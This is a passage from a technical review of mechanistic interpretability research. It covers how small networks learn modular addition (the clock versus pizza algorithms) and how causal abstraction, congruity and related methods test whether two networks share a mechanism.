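where every entry of $J$ is 1. At $\alpha = 0$, attention is uniform and simply adds up the tokens' vectors. At $\alpha = 1$, it is ordinary softmax attention. The team trained many one-layer transformers on addition with $p = 59$, each with a random value of $\alpha$, and kept those that answered every held-out pair correctly.

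These networks all have perfect accuracy, so the researchers needed other ways to tell the algorithms apart. They used two measurements:

- **Gradient symmetricity** compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in each number's embedding. The pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the two responses match. In the clock, they generally differ.
- **Distance irrelevance** measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference, relative to its variation among all pairs. It is low for the pizza because the difference largely determines the score.

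A typical pizza network scored 99% on the first measure and 0.17 on the second, while a typical clock network scored 33% and 0.85. The researchers also read the weights of a related network without attention. For one of its circles, 44 neurons together doubled the midpoint's angle, as the pizza algorithm requires.

Networks with low $\alpha$ mostly learned the pizza algorithm and those with high $\alpha$ mostly learned the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp change in between. The change came at a higher $\alpha$ in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than attention, because an attention weight is a single number however wide the network is.

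Some networks fell between the two types, possibly because they used the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. After several tries at a width of 1,024, the researchers also found a pizza network with full attention ($\alpha = 1$). One clock network showed a pizza-like pattern early in training that later faded. Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of deeper ones, had the circular embeddings that both algorithms use. The others arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not explain their algorithms.

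Restricting attention thus seems to have changed the algorithm as well as where the computation happened. In the Frozen-QK models, other weights adapted to the frozen ones, and training still produced induction heads. A similar adaptation here would have moved the clock's multiplication into the MLP layer, but the networks learned a method that doesn't need that multiplication.

Limited expressive power doesn't explain this. Doubling the angle of a midpoint $(x, y)$ exactly gives

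$$\left(\frac{x^2 - y^2}{x^2 + y^2},\;\; \frac{2xy}{x^2 + y^2}\right),$$

which is the clock's result for every pair that isn't exactly opposite. An MLP layer with enough neurons could approximate this function from the midpoint alone, and no pair is exactly opposite when $p = 59$. Training settled on absolute values, which are much easier to build from ReLU neurons.

### The case for a single algorithm

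*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two implementations of one method, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that a number's remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine its remainder after division by 91. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the first allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and 10 is the only number below 91 on both lists.

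A prime such as 59 can't be split up this way, but each circle in a trained network gives a similar but blurrier clue. It favours a group of answers close together on that circle, and only the right answer is favoured on every circle. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed for a clear winner grows only with the logarithm of $p$, and the number they counted in clock networks, pizza networks and MLPs grew at that rate. They also replaced the first-layer neurons' inputs with simple waves, and the networks usually remained fully accurate.

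They compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently. They therefore accept that the two networks compute their intermediate values differently. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, goes further and argues that the clock doesn't arise in practice.

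The dispute is about what reaches the MLP neurons. If $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles of the two numbers, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe a neuron's input, before ReLU, as

$$\cos(\theta_a + \phi) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi').$$

This formula contains no product of the two numbers. If $\phi = \phi'$, the neuron responds only to the midpoint, as in the pizza algorithm. If the two phases are unrelated, the neurons together encode both positions separately. Neither case gives the clock algorithm's point, so if the formula holds, attention hasn't added the angles before the MLP layer.

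They tested this on the clock and pizza networks published by Zhong and colleagues. In each network, they examined a group of neurons that used the same circle. The inputs to these neurons formed a filled disc in both networks, as midpoints do, whereas the clock algorithm would have put them on the edge of a circle. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the phases also had very similar distributions under uniform and full attention.

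This is strong evidence against a pure clock, but the networks still differ in important ways. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated the two older measurements and found that neither separates every network. Yet in a table they describe the difference in gradient symmetricity between uniform and full attention as "very strong". They also found that some neurons in full-attention networks receive an extra term that depends on $\theta_a + \theta_b$, and concluded that attention acts as a weak nonlinearity. Full attention therefore seems to do some of the multiplication, though less than the clock algorithm requires.

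Whether the two networks use the same algorithm depends on what we want a description of them to predict. The abstract description is enough to estimate how many circles a network will need for a larger $p$, but not to predict what happens when someone removes all but one circle. With one circle left, the pizza network failed completely on input pairs with certain differences between the two numbers, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on that difference. Anyone designing a formal test of shared mechanism also has to choose which differences between networks count.

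Even an abstract description that fits all these small networks may not fit a language model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds hours, days and months by first computing an ordinary base-10 sum, then converting the result to an hour, day or month. To find the month five months after October, it would add 10 and 5 to get 15, then convert 15 to March.

### MLP networks that receive both numbers

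With uniform attention, the network still uses an attention layer to bring the two numbers together. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to multiply numbers modulo 165, along with an MLP network that had no attention layer and received the two embeddings side by side. The MLP network performed as well as the transformer and generalised sooner.

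Side-by-side input makes attention unnecessary because it puts both numbers in front of every neuron. An MLP layer in a transformer reads the vector at only one position. Here, the network joins two embeddings of 128 numbers into one vector of 256, so each neuron computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1^\top e_a + w_2^\top e_b),$$

with separate weights for the two inputs. Such neurons can also approximate multiplication, because

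$$uv = \frac{(u+v)^2 - (u-v)^2}{4}$$

and ReLU neurons can approximate squares. This input format works because every problem has exactly two numbers in fixed places. As with other MLPs that receive a whole sequence, longer inputs would need more weights.

The comparison is only a short remark in an appendix, without figures for either network's speed. The MLP network also lacked the transformer's residual connections and its "=" token, so attention may not be the only reason for the difference in speed.

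One head's attention pattern in the transformer depended on which factors the two numbers shared with 165. Chen, Hasan and colleagues suggest that this head helps direct each product to the right part of the residual stream, but they acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. Even if the transformer relies on this head, the task doesn't require it, since the MLP network solved the task without any heads. The researchers didn't investigate how the MLP network does this.

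Multiplication modulo a prime is closely related to addition, because every nonzero number is a power of one fixed number and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, $2 = 3^2$ and $6 = 3^3$, so $2 \cdot 6 = 3^5 = 5$. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a transformer on multiplication modulo 113 and rearranged the numbers by exponent. In that order, 96.9% of the MLP neurons followed a wave of a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order. Modulo 165, some numbers can't be written as powers in this way. Chen, Hasan and colleagues propose that the transformer groups numbers by their common factors with 165 and uses a similar method within each group.

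How an MLP network receives the two numbers also affects what it learns. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that MLP networks given the sum of the embeddings learned the pizza algorithm's disc, whereas those given the embeddings side by side kept the two positions separate. Zhong and colleagues had also found that these two kinds of network behave very differently. Removing attention is therefore not enough to make a network learn the pizza algorithm.

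None of this explains why training finds circles at all. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, studied this question in an MLP network with separate weights for the two numbers. Each hidden unit has a list of weights for the first number, another for the second and another for the answer. Each list is a mixture of waves, and $u_r$, $v_r$ and $w_r$ are complex numbers that give the size and phase of frequency $r$ in the three lists. While the weights are small,

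$$\frac{du_r}{dt} \approx C\, w_r\, \overline{v_r} - \lambda u_r,$$

where $C$ is a constant, the bar marks the complex conjugate and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. Similar equations hold for $v_r$ and $w_r$.

Each frequency grows independently, at a rate that depends on the product of two of its own amplitudes. A frequency that starts slightly ahead therefore increases its lead until it dominates the unit. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) likewise describes a lottery in which the starting sizes and phases determine which frequency dominates. Weight decay shrinks units in which no frequency grows fast enough.

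Wang, Yao and colleagues also trained networks on addition with 10% of the training labels replaced at random. Without weight decay, the network memorised all the training examples, including the wrong ones, and got 0% of the held-out pairs right. With weight decay of $\lambda = 0.0001$, it got almost all the held-out pairs right, and with $\lambda = 0.001$ training failed to converge. The architecture could represent the general solution in every case, but whether training found it depended on the amount of weight decay.

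## Testing whether two networks share a mechanism

The dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms was about which differences between two networks should count as differences in mechanism. The same question arises for an attention layer and an MLP layer that produce the same outputs. To show that both layers compute those outputs in the same way, researchers need a description of the steps that fits both, and a rule for deciding when a description fits.

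Much of the formal work on such rules uses causal abstraction, a theory about when a simple description of a complicated system correctly captures the system's causes and effects. Researchers have applied it to weather patterns and human brains as well as neural networks. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends the theory and proposes it as a common language for mechanistic interpretability.

### Matching a small causal model to a network

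A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. In this theory, an explanation of a network is a small causal model whose variables match parts of the network. Intervening on a part of the network must have the effect that the small model predicts for changing the matching variable.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and must answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. $S_1$ records whether the first pair matches, $S_2$ records whether the second does, and the answer is "yes" if $S_1$ and $S_2$ are equal.

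Here is a simplified version of their example network, for inputs of 0 and 1. The hidden units compute

$$p = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad q = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3),$$

and the network answers "yes" if $|p - q| = 0$. The two units that make up $p$ correspond to $S_1$, because both are zero exactly when the first pair matches. The two units that make up $q$ correspond to $S_2$.

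An interchange intervention tests the match by running the network on one input and replacing the values of the units for $S_1$ with their values from a run on another input.

| Run | $p$ | $q$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | No |
| Input (0, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | No |
| First input, with $p$ from the second | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The algorithm predicts the change because both pairs now count as different. It explains the network if every such swap has the predicted effect.

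Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a network trained on this task matched the algorithm only after the researchers rotated the space of hidden activations. Each variable then corresponded to a set of directions in that space.

On this approach, an attention layer and an MLP layer share a mechanism if one small causal model matches both. Whether they match can depend on how detailed the model is, even for a neuron and the head that Huben and Morris built to copy it. Both match a model that computes $z$ and then $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$. A finer model computes the gate, $\mathrm{sig}(z)$, as a separate variable. This model matches the head, where the gate is an attention weight that researchers can change on its own. But it matches the neuron only if the sigmoid inside SiLU counts as a step.

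### When any shared explanation is enough

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, prove that researchers have to fix the level of detail in advance. If two networks counted as sharing a mechanism whenever some causal model matched both, any two networks with the same outputs on a task would qualify.

A causal model of a function that has only an input and an output matches every network that computes that function, because it has no intermediate variables to test. If matching the same causal model were enough for two networks to share a mechanism, the two small XOR networks compared earlier would share one, even though their hidden units carry different information.

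Asking for more detailed explanations doesn't help if any mapping is allowed. Sun and Toneva describe a larger network that runs both original networks side by side and averages their outputs. Each original network is an abstraction of the larger one, because a mapping can ignore the other half. They also argue that if each network has a component that doesn't affect its output, a mapping can relabel one network's states as the other's. This is possible because one real number can store several. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 gives 0.1324, from which both numbers can be recovered. A single spare unit could therefore hold all of another network's internal values.

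By this standard, a proof that attention heads can compute the same function as an MLP layer would also prove that they share its mechanism, so "mechanism" would mean no more than "function".

### Comparing many implementations

Sun and Toneva instead fix the level of detail and compare whole sets of networks. They call a network an implementation of an explanation if the explanation matches it. Two explanations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

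They estimate this with a measure called congruity, which doesn't require anyone to know what the explanations are. Given two networks, X and Y, it works as follows:

1. Make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Pick two variants of X and one network from Y's set. Check whether the first variant of X is closer to the second variant of X or to the network from Y's set. Two networks are close if a linear map can turn the internal vectors of each into those of the other with little error.
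3. Do the same with X and Y reversed, and repeat many times.

Let $f$ be the fraction of comparisons in which the two variants of the same network are closer. If X and Y share a mechanism, $f$ should be about one half. Congruity is

$$1 - |2f - 1|,$$

so it is 1 when $f = 0.5$, 0.2 when $f = 0.9$ and 0 when $f = 1$.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers. The model receives ten numbers between 1 and 10 and must decide whether they include each number exactly once. The researchers wrote six algorithms for it. Four begin by sorting the list, and one of these then checks that neighbouring numbers all differ by the same amount. The remaining two algorithms look for duplicates, for example by replacing each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list.

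They compiled each algorithm into transformer weights, then trained 100 variants of it with different sizes and weights. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm and low between different algorithms. It also reflected broad similarities, averaging 0.43 within the sorting group but only 0.01 between the sorting algorithms and the other two. However, the conditions were favourable because training had pushed each algorithm's variants to respond to interventions as the compiled model did. This probably made their internal vectors more alike than those of independently trained models.

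The second test used pretrained models and the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the small and medium GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and that Pythia models of many sizes use a different one. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by altering attention heads outside its known circuit. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and the researchers could not explain why.

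The low score between families is consistent with a difference in mechanism, but GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in their training data, tokenizers and position encodings, any of which could make their internal vectors less alike. A useful control would be to measure congruity between two models from different families that solve a task in the same way. If it were high, the 0.13 would be much stronger evidence of a difference in mechanism.

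Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that relate the distance between internal vectors to the distance between explanations. The lower bound is of little use because it is never above zero. It subtracts several error terms from the distance between vectors, and a lemma in the same paper implies that this distance never exceeds the sum of those terms. The upper bound includes the spread of each set of implementations, which can be large. The case for congruity therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

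### Many explanations for one network

Comparing the mechanisms of two networks is harder because a single network can have many explanations. Méloux and colleagues found more than 45,000 for their small XOR network. Each of 85 parts of the network could compute XOR alone, and each part's neurons could be read as logic gates in an average of 536 ways. They also found 159 perfect matches between the network and the two candidate algorithms.

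The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two to five units, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid location for exactly one algorithm. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but going beyond four gates made no clear further difference.

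XOR has only four possible inputs, so it is a weak test of an explanation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a similar problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In the main task, a sequence of five tokens appears a second time, and the model has to copy the token that followed it the first time. They divided words into four bands by how common they were in the training data, and added a mixed condition. For each condition and each of five Pythia models, they ran an automated search three times. The search deletes connections between components as long as the output barely changes, and the remaining connections form a circuit.

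The search seems to have picked each of the 75 circuits from many interchangeable sets of connections. Repeated searches within one band returned different circuits that worked equally well. Circuits for different bands looked specialised because they kept different connections and the ones for rare words were larger, but connections found for only one band also helped with words from the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

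A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it would have detected a real one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memorised pairs after another. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for copying and for recall, and the researchers' method detected the difference in all six. In the main experiment, the method could still have missed accuracy differences smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points, or differences between features inside a single component.

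Their results also depended on how they tested a circuit. Accuracy rose by as much as 85 percentage points when they kept every outgoing connection from the circuit's components, instead of only those the search had selected. Such a lenient test can make very different circuits look equally complete.

This is a reason to be cautious about the comparison of GPT-2 and Pythia. The evidence that they use different mechanisms came from circuits that researchers found in each model, and two circuits can have different components but perform the same computation.

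### Mappings that fit any algorithm

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if researchers may use any invertible mapping between a network's internal vectors and an algorithm's variables, then every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The theorem assumes that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for any given output, each layer has some vector that would produce it. It also assumes that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables and that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.

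This is because a sufficiently complicated mapping can do the algorithm's computation itself. Each input gives the network a different internal vector, so the mapping can identify the input from the vector, work out what the algorithm would answer, and choose a vector that makes the network give that answer. The network only has to turn the final vector into an output.

Researchers train a mapping on many interchange interventions and count how often the network then gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues did this for the task with two names, using an algorithm whose one intermediate variable records which name the sentence repeats. With a nonlinear mapping, they reached 100% agreement with the algorithm's predictions in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task.

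They also followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. It began to learn the task at about step 3,000, but an eight-layer nonlinear mapping matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. A linear mapping came close only in the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

The nonlinear mapping failed on names that were not in its training data. It had learned to handle particular names rather than to find a variable that the model uses for names in general.

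### What outputs alone can't reveal

Internal evidence is easy to misread, but for some questions behaviour provides no evidence at all, as He, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. Their example is a pair of networks, each with four units that are either on or off.

The first network is a chain. Unit 2 copies unit 1 and unit 3 copies unit 2, and each copy is correct 69.7% of the time. After two steps, unit 3 therefore matches the original value of unit 1 with probability

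$$0.697^2 + 0.303^2 \approx 0.578.$$

In the second network, each unit takes the other three as input and outputs whether an odd number of them are on. This output is correct 78% to 85% of the time, depending on the unit. At the second step, unit 1 combines the first-step outputs of units 2, 3 and 4. Unit 1's original value went into all three outputs, while each other unit's original value went into two and so cancels out. This leaves unit 1's original value, which the noisy result matches 57.8% of the time, as in the first network.

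An experimenter who sets unit 1 and reads the output two steps later can't tell the networks apart, however many times they repeat the test. But the internal units behave differently. In the chain, unit 2 depends only on unit 1, whereas in the second network it depends on three units. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time. Recording all four gives the same odds after about four trials.

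Translating an MLP layer exactly into attention heads creates a similar pair. Both versions give the same output for every input, so we can distinguish them only by examining their internals.

He and colleagues derive a general rule for how much evidence a claim about a mechanism needs. Let $D$ be the information per trial, in nats, that separates the real network from the most similar network for which the claim is false. A test that is certain to confirm a true claim eventually, and confirms a false one with probability at most $\alpha$, needs on average at least

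$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

trials. For $\alpha = 0.05$ and $D = 0.01$, that is about 300. If $D$ is zero, as it is for the input-output test above, no amount of data is enough.

They applied the rule to seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. A typical claim was that some set of at most three heads carries the answer. This means that copying those heads' outputs from another prompt makes the model give that prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. They confirmed 220 of 223 such claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each.

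Showing that no smaller set of heads is enough takes far more work, because the experimenter has to rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. For recalling a country's capital, He and colleagues showed that a 1.5-billion-parameter model needs exactly two heads, while a smaller and a larger model from the same family each need exactly three. All three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

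These results precisely show how many heads carry an answer, but different counts don't have to mean different algorithms. The count depends on the chosen threshold. In one model with the GPT-2 architecture, the number of heads needed to pass a 95% threshold went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training. A small change in how the model spread the same computation over its heads could have caused this.

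### Which matches should count

Geiger and colleagues respond to Sutter's theorem by separating implementation from explanation. They accept that a network implements an algorithm if some mapping makes the two match. Even a very complicated mapping gives a real kind of control, since anyone who has it can produce the effects the algorithm predicts. But they don't think every such match is a good explanation.

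In one of their examples, a second system for comparing pairs computes $S_1$ but never uses it, and works out the final answer directly from all four inputs. An ordinary swap of $S_1$ therefore doesn't change the answer. Yet someone can define $S_2$ as "whether $S_1$ agrees with the final answer", which gives the right value for every input. To imitate a change in $S_1$, they must rewrite the step that computes the final answer, and with enough rewriting the system matches the algorithm it seems not to use.

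Allowing only linear mappings rules out many artificial matches of this kind. The restriction is partly justified because each attention head and MLP layer begins by applying linear maps to the residual stream, so later layers can easily read information stored linearly. The results for Pythia-410M also support it. But networks don't always store information this way. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols by giving each position a different order of magnitude, which a linear mapping can't separate. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear mapping may partly learn the task itself.

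Requiring linearity doesn't make explanations unique either. Méloux and colleagues found their 159 perfect matches in groups of neurons without transforming the activations first.

A stricter requirement is that an explanation predict what happens in cases that weren't used to find it. If a network compares two pairs by first judging each pair, it should handle a new kind of object as soon as it can tell two of them apart. Sutter's nonlinear mappings failed such a test when the names changed, but did well on new sentences with familiar names, so the new cases have to differ in kind from the old ones. Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which variables located with linear mappings helped predict whether a model would get unusual versions of a task right, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira.

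The same requirement could make a comparison between attention and MLP layers much more convincing. Researchers would choose a causal model in advance, locate its variables in both networks using one set of inputs, and then predict the effects of intervening on those variables when the networks process a different kind of input. Networks with random weights would serve as a control, because a match in the trained networks would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism if the method also matched the causal model to random networks.

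Méloux and colleagues also consider accepting that a network can have several valid explanations. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Some apparent conflicts, such as the one over the clock and pizza algorithms, may disappear once researchers state how detailed their description of the network is.

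The XOR explanations are harder to reconcile because they all describe the same behaviour at the same level. Each correctly predicts the effects of its own interventions, so having many of them isn't a problem for someone who only wants to control the network. But two networks might share some of these explanations and not others, which makes it hard to say that they share "the" mechanism.
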